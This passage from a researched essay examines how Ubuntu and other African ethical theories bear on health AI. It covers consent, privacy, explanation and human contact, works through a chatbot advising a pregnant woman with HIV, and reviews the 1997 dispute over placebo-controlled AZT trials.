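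### May the community overrule a patient?

None of these philosophers was writing about AI, but an example shows how much their views differ. Suppose a district hospital wants to train a model on its patients' records. The elders agree, but one woman refuses.

Suppose a patient refuses to let a hospital use her records to improve an AI model. On the usual reading of Menkiti, her duties to the community come before her rights, so her refusal has little weight. Gyekye would grant her a right to refuse, then ask whether the good at stake is important enough to override it. A slightly more accurate model probably isn't important enough, but a model that could stop an epidemic might be. Metz would say that she has done nothing unfriendly, so the hospital may not treat her in a seriously unfriendly way, however useful her data are. This protects her only if using her records against her will is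 seriously unfriendly, which his principle doesn't settle.

Suppose instead that X-ray software flags her lungs, a test confirms tuberculosis, and she refuses to isolate. All three theories could now justify some pressure on her. If she would gladly isolate but can't, because her children will go hungry if she stops work, Gyekye can still appeal to the good of the community. Metz's principle fits her case badly, since she isn't really being unfriendly. He would naturally answer that her neighbours and the state should give her food and money before they consider confining her. A relational theory adds most in cases like this, because it makes support part of what morality requires.

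The philosopher Anthony Oyowe objects in *Strange Bedfellows* that a theory that treats communal harmony as the most fundamental value cannot ground individual freedom. Metz reads the objection as a dilemma in which his principle either supports human rights and isn't really communitarian, or is communitarian and cannot support them. He replies that his theory has one basic value, the dignity of beings who can form communal relationships. Freedom is part of such relationships, because people enter and stay in a real friendship of their own accord.

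The reply works on its own terms, but it means that Metz's theory will often lead to the same conclusion as a liberal one when someone refuses. Adopting it may therefore change the reasons for a consent rule more than the rule itself.

### A framework for research teams

Odero, Nderitu and Samuel (2024), in *The Ubuntu Way*, apply Ubuntu to health research that uses AI. They try to combine African thought with existing research ethics, which they think has served well for half a century. They first sort the ethical problems into four levels.

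At the individual level, researchers must protect the privacy, rights and welfare of the people whose data they use. At the community level, they must ask whether an algorithm discriminates and whether the community will have access to what the research produces. As an example of discrimination, Odero and colleagues cite an American system for choosing which seriously ill patients needed long-term care. It favoured white patients over others with the same medical problems.

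An ordinary review covers the other two levels much less. The national level concerns whether research has lasting value for the country. Odero and colleagues criticise short pilots that never become part of the health system and so waste money and time. The environmental level covers mining, the electricity that data centres use in places where homes don't have enough, and discarded hardware. A committee that reviews one study at a time will rarely ask what happens to the computers afterwards. People at African dump sites recover minerals from old electronics with acid baths, which harm them and their families.

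Odero and colleagues then give four principles and deliberately match each to principles already in international guidelines. They do not assign each principle to a level.

| Principle | Existing principles it includes | What it asks of a research team |
|---|---|---|
| Communalism and openness | Justice, beneficence, transparency, explainability | Work with the community as a partner, and consider the tool's effects on all its members |
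| Harmony and support | Fairness, accountability | Build tools that support community health services, leave nobody out, and answer to the community for harm |
| Research prioritisation and community empowerment | Justice, non-maleficence, sustainability | Do the research only if the infrastructure exists to share its results fairly, and limit environmental harm |
| Community-oriented decision-making | Safety, security | Seek the community's approval as well as each participant's consent, and involve members in design |

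The trial of AI Consult in Nairobi had individual consent, ethics approval and Kenyan researchers, so it would do well on an ordinary checklist. Under this framework, the team would also have needed some form of community approval, a way to answer to that community afterwards, and a plausible way to extend the tool from Penda's private clinics to poorer patients elsewhere. But it is hard to say whose approval would count, because people who use the same city clinic may have no elders in common and may never have met. Odero and colleagues call the unclear meaning of "community" Ubuntu's biggest limitation.

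The third principle is the most demanding. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's rules for research on people, already requires sponsors to plan for participants' access to a successful treatment after a trial. Odero and colleagues want fair access for the most vulnerable people in general, with the means of providing it in place before the research begins. Taken literally, this requirement could stop research in the districts that most need it. They also write that research must ensure long-term infrastructure is established, which suggests that a team could build what is missing, and that would be a more sensible requirement.

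The first principle, beneficence, has a bigger problem. Odero and colleagues explain it as "seeking the greatest good for the greatest number", which is the slogan of utilitarianism. Metz rejected similar reasoning because of the case of a patient whose organs could save others. A hospital that took one woman's records to help thousands of others could meet Odero and colleagues' standard but not Metz's. Two research teams could therefore both say that they follow Ubuntu and still handle her records in opposite ways.

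### The same idea applied to data

*Data Ethics in the Era of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Djiberou Mahamadou, Ochasi and Altman, 2024) starts from a definition of right action close to Metz's, that people act rightly insofar as they respect the human ability to live in community, ease conflict or build friendships. It then discusses specific problems with health data, including consent, privacy, ownership, bias and sharing.

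They are more specific than Odero and colleagues about money. They say institutions should treat publicly funded health data as a public good and use the profits to provide health benefits for everyone, and that patients should also benefit when a company uses their data. They also ask whether AI is appropriate at all, which means comparing it with approaches that don't use AI and checking that a clinic has the data, skills and computing power to keep it going. They say little about mining, electricity or waste.

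Odero and colleagues are inconsistent about consent. In one passage, the consent of village heads or elders "may be sufficient for research" in a communitarian setting, so elders could enrol the woman who refused to share her records. In another, elders' consent is an extra protection on top of individual consent, so they could not enrol her. Odero and colleagues seem to intend the second rule.

The second rule is safer, but it gives the elders a veto. They could stop a willing woman from joining a study of a chatbot that answers questions about contraception. Neither paper explains what a research team should do then, though Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues recognise that a communitarian approach has difficulty when an individual's interests compete with a gatekeeper's.

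Most of the two papers' demands restate existing principles. The WHO's guidance already includes privacy, safety, transparency, accountability, freedom from bias and limiting environmental damage. The papers go beyond principlism in asking that a group have its own say in whether research goes ahead, that the community help define what counts as a benefit or a harm, and that fair access be a condition of starting. Even these demands have precedents in African research ethics. *Model framework for governance of genomic research and biobanking in Africa* (Yakubu, Tindana and colleagues, 2018) had already called for community engagement throughout a project, protection against harm to groups, and a plan for sharing benefits.

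### Is Ubuntu obsolete?

Some African philosophers would rather drop Ubuntu. In *The end of ubuntu*, Matolino and Kwindingwi (2013) argue that Ubuntu in South Africa after apartheid has been a project of the new black elite, who promote it as the authentic way to be African. They add that similar campaigns elsewhere on the continent ended in political and social failure. They also argue that the conditions for living by Ubuntu no longer exist, because it depended on small, close communities with little division of labour, which industry and city life have broken up.

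In his reply, *Just the beginning for ubuntu*, Metz (2014) largely accepts the first argument as a description of politics but denies that it counts against the philosophy. He notes that people have misused the theory of evolution to argue against helping the poor, which does not make the theory less true. He adds that if philosophers have any influence over politicians, they can use it to criticise such misuse.

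He answers the second argument by pointing out that people in Johannesburg can still be caring, respectful and generous, and that Ubuntu always included hospitality to strangers. He also grants that a government office that treats people as numbers offers little sense of togetherness. But officials who bent the rules for people they liked would serve the public worse, and standard procedures let the state help far more people. The same reasoning could justify the software that sorts pregnant women's questions by urgency for PROMPTS in Kenya. The sorting is impersonal, but it may help a limited number of staff reach the women who need them most.

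Metz seems to be right that a modern city doesn't make Ubuntu impossible, but he says in his 2011 article that he is not trying to spell out a principle that anyone has held before. If so, a ministry can't adopt his theory on the grounds that its citizens already believe it. It would have to argue that the theory is correct, in which case it should apply in Norway as well as in Kenya. Odero and colleagues want to argue both ways, saying that their approach fits African values and could also improve research ethics internationally. The first claim needs evidence about what people in the communities believe, and the second needs a philosophical argument.

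The dispute continued for years. Matolino (2015) answered Metz in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu*, and Koenane and Olatunji (2017) took Metz's side in *Is it the end or just the beginning of ubuntu?*. A later article, *"The end of ubuntu": An extension of Matolino's scepticism*, interprets the original attack as pushing advocates of African ideals to defend those ideals better and match them to how they operate in reality. This is good advice for health AI. A research team that cites Ubuntu in its protocol should be able to say who in the district lives by it and how those people make decisions.

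### One idea for a whole continent

Odero and colleagues find the concept of ubuntu in nearly all the Bantu languages, which are spoken across much of central, eastern and southern Africa, and mention the Swahili equivalent, *utu*. But Akan and Yoruba are not Bantu languages, and hundreds of millions of Africans take much of their moral guidance from Islam or Christianity. The team that wrote vaccination messages for northern Nigeria, for example, appealed to religious leaders and the emir.

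This objection arose in practice when Yakubu and colleagues were writing a framework for H3Africa, a genetics programme that American and British funders backed with $76 million. They first chose Ubuntu as the framework's philosophical basis, but stakeholders outside southern Africa resisted because they associated the idea with that region and with the struggle against apartheid. The team replaced it with a more general view based on solidarity, which emphasises reciprocity, consultation and accountability.

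This is probably the best evidence available on whether Ubuntu represents the continent, although it comes from consultations with stakeholders and not from a survey of the public. The compromise has a broader basis but is no longer distinctively African, because reciprocity, consultation and accountability are as easy to accept in Stockholm as in Accra or Cairo. Gwagwa and colleagues, who favour Ubuntu, concede that its communitarian approach isn't unique to Africa, but argue that using it would still have practical and symbolic value in bringing Africans into debates about AI. That is a stronger reason to include Ubuntu among the sources of global rules than to apply it to a Ghanaian or an Egyptian who doesn't recognise it.

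Even philosophers writing about a single African tradition can disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* describes a debate between Gyekye and Kwasi Wiredu, another Ghanaian philosopher, about how the Akan understand personhood. In *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics*, de Vries (2024), who had helped to write the H3Africa framework, complains that writers on ethics treat Ubuntu as settled and apply it almost as a formula. In her view, treating Ubuntu as Africa's only contribution repeats the old mistake of believing that Africa is short of theories.

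De Vries prefers the work of Francis Nyamnjoh, an anthropologist at the University of Cape Town. Nyamnjoh holds that every person and every body of knowledge is incomplete, and that people learn by meeting others who know different things. A developer who took this seriously would expect to learn from a village health worker, and expect her to learn something too. The theory has the advantage of not dividing the world into African and Western. But it is mainly about the attitude to bring to a disagreement, and gives less help with deciding whose refusal should prevail.

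### Vagueness and hierarchy

Critics in South Africa often say that Ubuntu is too vague to settle a case. Metz quotes one commentator who said its meaning in court "depends on what a judge had for breakfast". Nyasha Mboti, whom de Vries cites, calls definitions of Ubuntu "consistently and purposefully fuzzy". Even *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare*, which uses Ubuntu to work out who is responsible when health AI goes wrong, accepts that the idea has no single definition.

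The four principles of medical ethics are also vague, and committees still use them. Metz's version of Ubuntu is at least as precise and does rule things out, but he gets this precision by choosing one interpretation among several. A committee that only writes "Ubuntu" into its guidelines has not chosen between Menkiti, Gyekye and Metz, so it has not decided whether the elders can overrule the woman with the hospital records. It could fix this by adding one sentence, for example that nobody may consent on behalf of a competent adult.

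The worry about hierarchy is more serious, because vague appeals to the community tend to favour whoever already speaks for it. According to De Vries, African women theorists have warned that emphasising communitarianism helps to preserve patriarchy. In *Communal Social Architecture, Individual Capacities, and Menkiti's Personhood*, Ikuenobe reports that Oyowe has criticised Menkiti's idea of personhood as unfairly gendered. If people earn personhood by fulfilling the roles their community gives them, a woman given a subordinate role may have to accept it to count as a full person.

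Outsiders may also do badly. Odero and colleagues write that Ubuntu was historically a local idea, and that some communities regarded people of other ethnic groups as less than human. *Xenophobia and the end of ontological ubuntu* (2022) cites xenophobia as a reason to doubt that Africans are communal by nature in a way that Westerners are not. In health AI, a migrant could be missing from both the training data and the meeting where the community approves the project.

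It would be unfair to say that Ubuntu as such supports patriarchy or xenophobia. Gyekye holds that an individual can examine her community's customs and reject them. Metz gives equal dignity to everyone with the capacity for communal relationships, and in a later restatement, *A Relational Theory of Dignity and Human Rights*, he stresses that dignity does not depend on belonging to a group. But these points concern the theory, and in practice a research team usually meets a community through its chief, elders or clinic managers. Unless the team also speaks to women, younger people and migrants separately, it may record the agreement of a few powerful people as everyone's consent.

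## What respect requires in consent, privacy and explanation

A research team that speaks only to a chief has arguably failed to respect everyone else in the community, but people disagree about what respect involves. In principlism, it means respect for autonomy, which the South African bioethicist Kevin Behrens wants to replace with "respect for persons". Renaming the principle matters only if it changes how clinics act, for example when they ask for consent or decide who may know a diagnosis.

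### From autonomy to persons

BioEdge's *More Ubuntu, less autonomy, says South African bioethicist* quotes Behrens's complaint that the usual idea of autonomy gives people a right to make health decisions "entirely on their own". In his view, most Africans think people should make such decisions with their families and communities. He adds that even people raised in individualist societies, if they are honest, want their loved ones' support.

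This is a bit unfair to autonomy, since principlism already lets a patient involve her family. Behrens's version still adds something by dividing persons into those with agency, whose choices others should respect, and those without it, such as infants, whom others should protect. Principlism protects infants too, but through beneficence and non-maleficence. Behrens also requires clinics to respect a patient's relationships. A nurse who gives a patient accurate information and a consent form, but never asks who will look after her at home, has respected her autonomy but perhaps not her relationships.

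The main risk is that somebody has to decide who has agency. A family could say that a teenage wife or a woman with depression lacks it, and overrule her for her own protection. The phrase can also fit opposing views. *African Ethics, Respect for Persons, and Moral Dissent* (Jecker, 2022) describes two ways of respecting dignity, one linked to strong communitarianism and one to moderate. A patient who disagrees with her community therefore can't tell from the phrase alone how much protection she has. Read literally, though, Behrens lets a competent adult decide for herself.

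The phrase "respect for persons" isn't distinctively African either. The Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics, already used it, and *Principlism, medical individualism, and health promotion in resource-poor countries* traces the principle to the liberal tradition of Enlightenment Europe. In *Revisiting respect for persons*, Subramani and Biller-Andorno (2022) of the University of Zurich also argue that bioethicists have wrongly reduced respect for persons to respect for people's capacity to decide. This agreement makes Behrens's complaint more plausible, but it weakens the complaint as a reason for separate rules for Africa.

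*Beyond Abstract Compliance* adopts his principle for AI. Its example of disrespect is a system built on data that developers scraped from the internet without the owners' consent. A defender of autonomy would also object to that, so the example doesn't show what the new principle changes.

Researchers seem to have done little to turn such proposals into working rules. For *Translating and Adapting Research Bioethical Principles to the African Socio-Cultural Contexts*, Njie-Carr, Senghore and colleagues (2026) searched two databases, found 7,175 articles and analysed 68. Only 25 of the 68 reported original research. Three, all South African, worked with an ethical framework, and none adapted the Western principles to African settings. The review covered only papers in English on research ethics, and it may have used a strict definition of adaptation, since Odero and colleagues did match Ubuntu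 principles to existing ones in 2024. The reviewers often disagreed when they coded the papers independently, with agreement scores from 0.18 to 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement), and they settled the differences by discussion.

Njie-Carr and colleagues propose their own model, which keeps the four Western principles at the centre but varies how researchers apply them according to six themes, including language, communal responsibility and local tradition. The model also borrows Geert Hofstede's theory of culture, which rates societies on traits such as how readily people accept unequal power. Hofstede developed the theory to study workplaces, and researchers have done little to validate it in Africa. Where people accept hierarchy, Njie-Carr and colleagues want research teams to respect it, involve leaders early and obtain the community's consent. This seems risky because people at the bottom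 of a hierarchy may accept it only because they have no choice. The model still needs testing in real communities.

### Consent

Under the individual version of consent, a patient must receive full information, be able to understand and use it, and authorise the procedure without pressure. Mwinsa, Ferguson and Griffiths (2026), in *Data-Driven HIV Humanitarianism, Data Colonialism, and Data Ethics*, report wide agreement on these conditions, though not on the reasons for them.

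The relational version brings in the family and the community, either as advisers or as people whose permission counts. The Nigerian scholar Ayodele Jegede supports the advisory role, arguing that research without community engagement can leave people without properly informed consent, according to *Decolonisation and Self-Regulation as Alternative Paths to Data Science Health Research Governance*. This is easy to accept, since a public meeting may raise questions that a patient alone with a form would not think of.

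Consent is more difficult when relatives must give permission first. *South African traditional values and beliefs regarding informed consent* (Akpa-Inyang and Chima, 2021) quotes a researcher in rural KwaZulu-Natal who needed the agreement of the grandmother and the father before she could talk to a mother and child. If they had refused, the mother might never have heard about the study. If consent is the individual's decision, their refusal should not have counted. The quotation is good evidence that such gatekeepers exist, but it comes from the researcher, so we don't know whether the mother minded.

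Khan and Ewuoso (2024), in *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care*, warn against assuming that a community leader who influences a patient's decision is pressuring the patient. The leader may have useful experience, and the patient may feel reassured. They are right to warn against this assumption, but only the patient can say whether the influence felt like reassurance or pressure.

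HIV testing in Zambia is a harder case. Since 2017, government policy has required health facilities to offer a test to everyone who seeks care. The policy lets patients opt out but also requires staff to test high-risk groups. *Weighing informed consent* (Ferguson, Mwinsa and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff have pressed patients repeatedly, refused care to some who declined and tested others without permission. The full paper, *International bioethics, Ubuntu and HIV testing in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Mwinsa, Kasoka and colleagues, 2025), concludes that both the policy and the practice violate international standards of consent but are compatible with a bioethics based on Ubuntu.

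Part of their argument is that rich countries weigh consent against public health, so Zambia may do so for HIV. During the COVID pandemic, many countries let people travel or enter public places only if they accepted tests and vaccines. In Washington state, a judge allowed a health department to detain a woman with tuberculosis who had refused treatment.

The argument shows that consent isn't absolute, but I doubt it justifies turning patients away. COVID and tuberculosis spread through the air to people who can't easily protect themselves, whereas HIV mostly spreads through sex and from mother to child. Refusing care also abandons a person the clinic should help if it values solidarity. The practice may not work either, because about 89% of Zambians with HIV already know their status, against a target of 95%, and the rest may be the people most likely to avoid a clinic that pressures them.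 Other versions of Ubuntu might also reject it. On Metz's principle, for example, a patient who declines a test hasn't done anything seriously unfriendly.

Consent gets more complicated when someone reuses data years later. Zambia's SmartCare system stores the records of HIV patients, and AI programs look for patterns in them. A woman who agreed to a blood test did not necessarily agree to this analysis. Mwinsa, Ferguson and Griffiths think consent should continue after collection, so that people learn about later uses and authorise them. They cite a 2025 Nigerian case in which a court ordered Domino's Pizza to pay a customer three million naira. He had given his details to a different company to order food, and Domino's then sent him 16 marketing messages.

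Under the individual version, the hospital should therefore ask each patient again. But some patients will have moved or died, and a letter about an HIV study could reveal a diagnosis to whoever opens it. Under the relational version, a body accountable to the community could approve new uses and make sure patients share the benefits. That would be more practical, but it would let the majority approve the use of records from someone who would have refused. A hospital could reduce the conflict by seeking the community's approval and giving individuals a simple way to opt out.

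### Privacy

In the individual view of privacy, the patient decides who may know her diagnosis. The South African Medical Association recommends that health workers not disclose a patient's HIV status to anyone else, including family and sexual partners, without the patient's informed consent. The protocol for Igugu Lethu, a study of HIV testing for couples in rural KwaZulu-Natal, follows this advice.

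In *HIV/AIDS reduces the relevance of the principle of individual medical confidentiality*, Ndebele, Mfutso-Bengo and Masiye argue that doctors in Bantu-speaking communities should treat a diagnosis as confidential to the family rather than to the patient alone, since relatives often pay for treatment, cook, nurse the patient and remind her to take her medicine. Traditional healers already see patients together with their families. According to Pandey, in *Who Gets to Decide What is Ethical Health AI?*, patients and families in many South Asian societies often prefer the doctor to tell the family first about a life-threatening illness.

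Ndebele and colleagues are inconsistent about a patient who objects to her relatives being told. In one passage they say staff should inform the appropriate relatives even against her wishes, but later they say staff should ask for her consent and override a refusal only if someone else may be seriously harmed. Parts of their case are also out of date. They wrote when few Africans could get HIV treatment and most patients who died did so at home. Now 98% of Zambians diagnosed with HIV take the medicines. Relatives still matter, but a patient who takes a daily pill and feels well has less need to tell them.

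Which relative the clinic has in mind also matters. *HIV testing and care in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Malawi and Uganda* reports that people with HIV typically tell their partners less often than they tell other family members. Some health workers give partners priority instead. Maternity staff in one Kenyan study couldn't imagine a husband not learning of his wife's positive test, and counsellors in Malawi sometimes bent the rules to let partners or relatives know. *If the patients decide not to tell what can we do?* (Njozing, Edin and colleagues, 2011) describes the frustration of counsellors in Cameroon when patients were reluctant to tell their partners.

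A partner has a claim that a mother or brother lacks, because the partner may catch the virus. Laar, DeBruin and Craddock (2015), in *Partner notification in the context of HIV*, explain that the public health case for telling partners starts from the idea that they are entitled to know. People who aren't communitarians can accept this too, since many defenders of individual privacy allow a doctor to warn someone in serious danger. The distinctively relational claim is that relatives who are not in danger should also know, because they are part of the patient's life and will share the burden.

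Software can reveal a diagnosis even if no one decides to share it. Mwinsa, Ferguson and Griffiths retell the story of how Target, an American retailer, worked out from a teenager's shopping that she was pregnant and sent her coupons for baby clothes before her father knew. A clinic's text messages could reveal a condition more directly, because the whole household can see a reminder about HIV medicine on a shared phone, whichever version of privacy the clinic has adopted.

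### Explanation

Khan and Ewuoso call an AI system a black box when neither the clinician nor the patient can understand why it produced its answer, because of how the system itself works. They describe three gaps that this opens:

1. Knowledge exchange: the clinician can't pass on reasons that she can't find out.
2. Responsibility: people are normally to blame for an act only if they controlled it and knew what they were doing. A clinician who follows an opaque recommendation may meet neither condition, and software can't pay compensation.
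3. Informed decision: the patient has to accept or refuse without knowing why the system prefers one treatment.

Suppose an AI system recommends a blood transfusion for a patient with severe anaemia. The advice may be medically sound, but if she is a Jehovah's Witness, her religion forbids transfusions. Khan and Ewuoso point out that nobody can tell whether the system took her beliefs into account.

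Under the individual version of the rule, the clinic owes the patient the information she needs to decide. Under the relational version, it also owes the people she decides with an explanation, including whose knowledge went into the tool. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* says developers should record whom they consulted and how they built those people's values into the system. Explaining a recommendation to other people can conflict with the patient's privacy. A nurse can't explain to a husband why the software recommended HIV medicine for his wife without telling him that she has HIV.

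Khan and Ewuoso conclude that black-box AI is deeply problematic in patient care but acceptable for tasks such as filing, staff rotas and triage. Triage is an odd inclusion, because the software behind PROMPTS affects which pregnant women get help first, and a mistake there could matter more than a poor explanation of a treatment.

They would also let patients choose opaque AI if they know its limits. Such a patient in effect agrees to give uninformed consent and accepts some of the responsibility if things go wrong. That seems too hard on someone with no other clinic to go to. It would probably be easier to close the responsibility gap with a law that makes the developer or the clinic pay for harm, without anyone having to prove who understood the software.

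One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, and patients reasonably take them. Khan and Ewuoso reply that an accurate system may still fail to account for a patient's values, and that even an explainable one could have been trained on biased data. Both points are true, but they suggest that opacity isn't the main problem. A clinic can avoid offering a transfusion to a Jehovah's Witness by asking patients about their beliefs, whether or not anyone understands the model.

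Explanations that software produces after the fact are also of uncertain value. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* reports that they may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the software presents them and how clinicians interpret them. Chatbots add to the problem because they can write a convincing reason that played no part in producing the advice. Most patients would probably find it more useful to know how often the tool is wrong for people like them, what other options they have, and who is responsible for mistakes.

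### Human contact

Patients who ask a clinic a question can no longer assume that a person will answer. A rule based on individual choice would require the clinic to tell patients when they are talking to software and let them ask for a person. On a relational view, contact with another person is part of the care. Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, argues that the drive to put AI into every part of life may endanger values that nearly all versions of sub-Saharan African ethics prize. A chatbot can write a kind message without feeling the sympathy that Metz's concept of solidarity requires.

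The two rules conflict when a patient prefers the chatbot, perhaps because she does not want to discuss HIV with a nurse who knows her aunt. Under the individual rule, her preference settles the matter. Someone with a relational view could worry that she will face the illness alone, and that the clinic will stop employing the nurse if enough patients choose the chatbot. The second worry is a good one, because each patient's choice may be reasonable and still leave later patients without the option of seeing a nurse.

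But human contact isn't always solidarity, as when staff pressured the Zambian patients into HIV tests. A chatbot may also not replace anyone if the patient would otherwise have to wait until the next clinic day. Khan and Ewuoso suggest that hospitals could use AI for routine administration and move the staff it frees to patient care. A ministry short of money could just as easily cut those posts, so a relational assessment of a chatbot would have to include the staffing plan.

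### Advising a pregnant woman with HIV

Suppose a rural clinic runs a chatbot for pregnant women. One of them tests positive for HIV, starts treatment, and that evening asks it what she should do now. The chatbot can explain her medicines, which greatly reduce the chance of passing the virus to her baby. Its designers also have to decide whether it should suggest involving her husband or her mother.

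The reasons for involving her mother and her husband are different. Her mother isn't at risk but might help with money, travel and the baby. Her husband could help too, but he also needs a test because he may already have the virus or may catch it. A chatbot that just told her to involve her family would miss this difference. The best advice also depends on her circumstances, as the table shows.

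| Her situation | Individual reading | Relational reading |
|---|---|---|
| She expects her husband to be supportive | Offer to help her tell him, if she wants to | Recommend telling him as a normal part of care |
| She wants to tell only her mother | Help her do that | Help her do that, and explain why her husband needs a test |
| She wants to tell no one, but feels safe | Accept her decision and offer counselling | Ask what worries her and look for someone she trusts; on some versions, a nurse may tell her husband |
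| She fears that her husband will be violent | Don't suggest telling him; offer a nurse's help with her safety | The same, and help her find support elsewhere |

The readings conflict most when she feels safe but refuses to tell her husband. The Igugu Lethu protocol has a sensible compromise for participants who are not on treatment and have not told their partners. Counsellors arrange treatment, advise abstinence or condoms, and offer to help the participant tell the partner, but they don't tell the partner themselves. Treatment that keeps the virus undetectable prevents sexual transmission, so the husband's risk falls as treatment brings her virus under control. He could still complain that he was given no reason to get tested. The clinic could invite the partners of all its pregnant patients for a test, so that an invitation wouldn't reveal anyone's result.

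If her husband has beaten her before, the news could lead him to do it again or throw her out. A careful relational theory doesn't require her to tell him, because violence is the opposite of the relationship it values. Her mother might still be a great help, if she kept the news from him. But a cruder version of the theory, in which the husband speaks for the household, would produce dangerous advice, and a developer could easily end up with it by telling the chatbot only that African families make decisions together.

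The chatbot has no information about whether a woman's husband is supportive or violent. Waiting to suggest that she involve a supportive husband delays his help by a few days, but encouraging her to tell a violent one may harm her permanently. The designers should therefore have the chatbot ask her privately before it suggests involving anyone.

A chatbot can't tell who is holding the phone, so a nurse could ask the woman at the clinic, with no relatives in the room, whether anyone else reads her messages and what the chatbot may mention. Until she has answered, its messages should look like ordinary appointment reminders. When the chatbot raises the subject, it should ask whether she would like help from anyone, and whether telling anyone would put her in danger. If she says it would, or her answer is unclear, a trained person should take over. Nothing should go to her husband or mother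 unless she asks for it.

This is acceptable on the individual reading because she controls the information, and on the relational one because the clinic takes her relationships seriously and asks the person who knows best which of them are caring. People who hold the two views may still disagree about what to do after she says no. Someone with a relational view might want the chatbot to ask again each month, while a defender of autonomy might see that as the kind of pressure that Zambian patients experienced. It seems reasonable to me for the chatbot to ask once more, after she has had time to think, and to leave any further discussion to a nurse.

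Asking her first favors some cultures' norms over others, though. In the KwaZulu-Natal community where a grandmother and a father had to approve a conversation with a mother, those relatives might resent a private question on her phone. The clinic could hold a public meeting to explain the practice to families and hear their objections before anyone's test result is at stake.

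## Which standards should hold everywhere

A clinic that asks a pregnant woman in private before it involves her relatives is following a standard that some of those relatives reject. To defend it, the clinic has to claim that the standard holds in their community too, whatever most people there think. Contraception raises the same problem more sharply. Imagine a health ministry about to launch a chatbot in a district where most adults believe that sex outside marriage is wrong. After several public meetings, a clear majority asks the ministry to make the chatbot refuse contraceptive advice to unmarried women. Some unmarried women in the district want the advice, and without it some of them will become pregnant or catch HIV. (They are all adults, so what to tell children is a separate question.)

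An ethical universalist thinks some moral standards hold for everyone, whatever their culture, and would ask whether one applies here. An ethical relativist would look only at what this society believes. An ethical pluralist thinks several moral outlooks can be reasonable, though not every outlook is. Pluralists can also be universalists, because they may think every reasonable outlook includes certain standards.

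### Disagreement, relativism and different conditions

People who argue for local standards may be making any of these claims:

1. Disagreement: cultures differ in their moral beliefs.
2. Relativism: no moral standard holds across cultures.
3. Different conditions: one principle can require different acts in different places.

In *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, James Rachels lists six claims that people tend to bundle together. He points out that they are independent, so some could be false even if others are true.

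Disagreement doesn't entail relativism. People disagree about whether vaccines cause infertility, but the answer doesn't change from village to village depending on what people believe. The philosopher Steven Lukes makes the same point about morality, according to Philosophy Now's *Moral Relativism by Steven Lukes*.

Long-lasting moral disagreement is at least some evidence for relativism, because doctors can test a claim about vaccines but nobody has a test for moral claims. But a lot of moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. For example, Akan parents who hold back their grief for fear that grieving causes infertility may love their children just as much as parents who weep openly.

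The claim about different conditions is compatible with universalism. A TB programme might want to find as many cases as it can without overwhelming its laboratory. Applying that same principle everywhere, it might choose one X-ray cut-off for a district with a lot of TB and another for a district with little.

Much of the case for local standards is compatible with universal principles. Critics who point to missing courts or badly chosen fairness checks can still think the same basic principles hold in Oslo and Lusaka. Relativism becomes relevant when someone makes a stronger claim, for example that elders may enrol an unwilling adult in a study because their culture allows it.

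### The 1997 dispute over HIV trials

The main precedent is a dispute over drug trials. In 1994, researchers reported that the drug AZT had cut mother-to-child transmission of HIV from 25.5% to 8.3%. The women took it from as early as the 14th week of pregnancy and received it by drip during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. The drug alone cost $800 per mother, according to *Racist exploitation or exploitation of racism?* (Bayer, 1998). Poor countries couldn't afford this, and many women there saw no doctor early in pregnancy.

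Researchers in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean therefore tried simpler regimens. *Tuskegee Redux?*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that a typical regimen gave women AZT tablets late in pregnancy and cost about $50, and that the trials included around 17,000 women. Of the 16 trials, 15 had a placebo group. The US government funded nine of those, other governments five, and UNAIDS one. American ethics committees would not have allowed a placebo group in the United States, because women there could already get the full treatment.

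Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, two doctors at the American advocacy group Public Citizen, objected to the placebo trials. Public Citizen's *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials Which Administer Placebos* estimated that 1,504 babies would die unnecessarily. It also criticized a double standard, since both US-funded studies inside the United States gave every woman an effective drug. Lurie and Wolfe supported research on cheaper regimens but wanted an equivalence trial, comparing the short course with the long one instead of with a placebo.

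Marcia Angell (1997), in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, an editorial in the New England Journal of Medicine, argued from equipoise, the principle that researchers may assign patients to treatments at random only if they have no good reason to think one is better. The Declaration of Helsinki called for every participant, including those in control groups, to receive the best proven treatment, and Angell accused the trials' defenders of replacing "best" with "local". She called this ethical relativism and warned that sponsors could exploit it to run studies in poor countries that they couldn't run at home.

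Angell also compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched 412 poor Black men with syphilis for decades and left them untreated even after penicillin became available. One excuse at Tuskegee was that the men would probably not have been treated anyway, and she heard the same excuse in 1997. Two members of the journal's editorial board resigned over the comparison, according to *Clinical trials in developing countries* (Studdert and Brennan, 1998). The comparison seems unfair in one respect, because the Tuskegee researchers deceived the men. The women in the AZT trials gave consent, though some critics doubted how well informed they were.

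African researchers were among the trials' main defenders. The American AIDS researcher David Ho wrote in *Time* that African scientists had sought the American funding themselves. They chose placebos because they wanted a quick answer about a treatment their countries could provide. Ho borrowed the phrase "ethical imperialism" from Edward Mbidde of Uganda to describe the imposition of Western views. But some doctors in South Africa said the placebo groups were morally unjustifiable, and that African scientists should press their governments to spend more on HIV and less on defence.

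In July 1997 the American agencies stressed that women at the trial sites normally received no preventive treatment. Later that year their directors, Harold Varmus and David Satcher, replied to the critics in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries*. Bayer reports that they now rejected the earlier argument as "too simple" and defended placebos on scientific grounds. If an equivalence trial found the short course worse than the long one, a ministry that couldn't afford the long course still wouldn't know whether the short one was better than nothing. A placebo trial would answer that question directly, probably with fewer women and in less time.

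In February 1998, the placebo trial in Thailand found that a short course of the drug cut transmission by 51%. The sponsors stopped using placebos there and in Côte d'Ivoire. A Ugandan trial that had begun in November 1997 also dropped its placebo groups, according to the National Academies' *Review of the HIVNET 012 Perinatal HIV Prevention Study* (2005). Studdert and Brennan note that both sides claimed the Thai result proved them right. The trial had given the defenders a clear and useful answer, but some babies in the placebo group caught HIV when the drug could have protected them.

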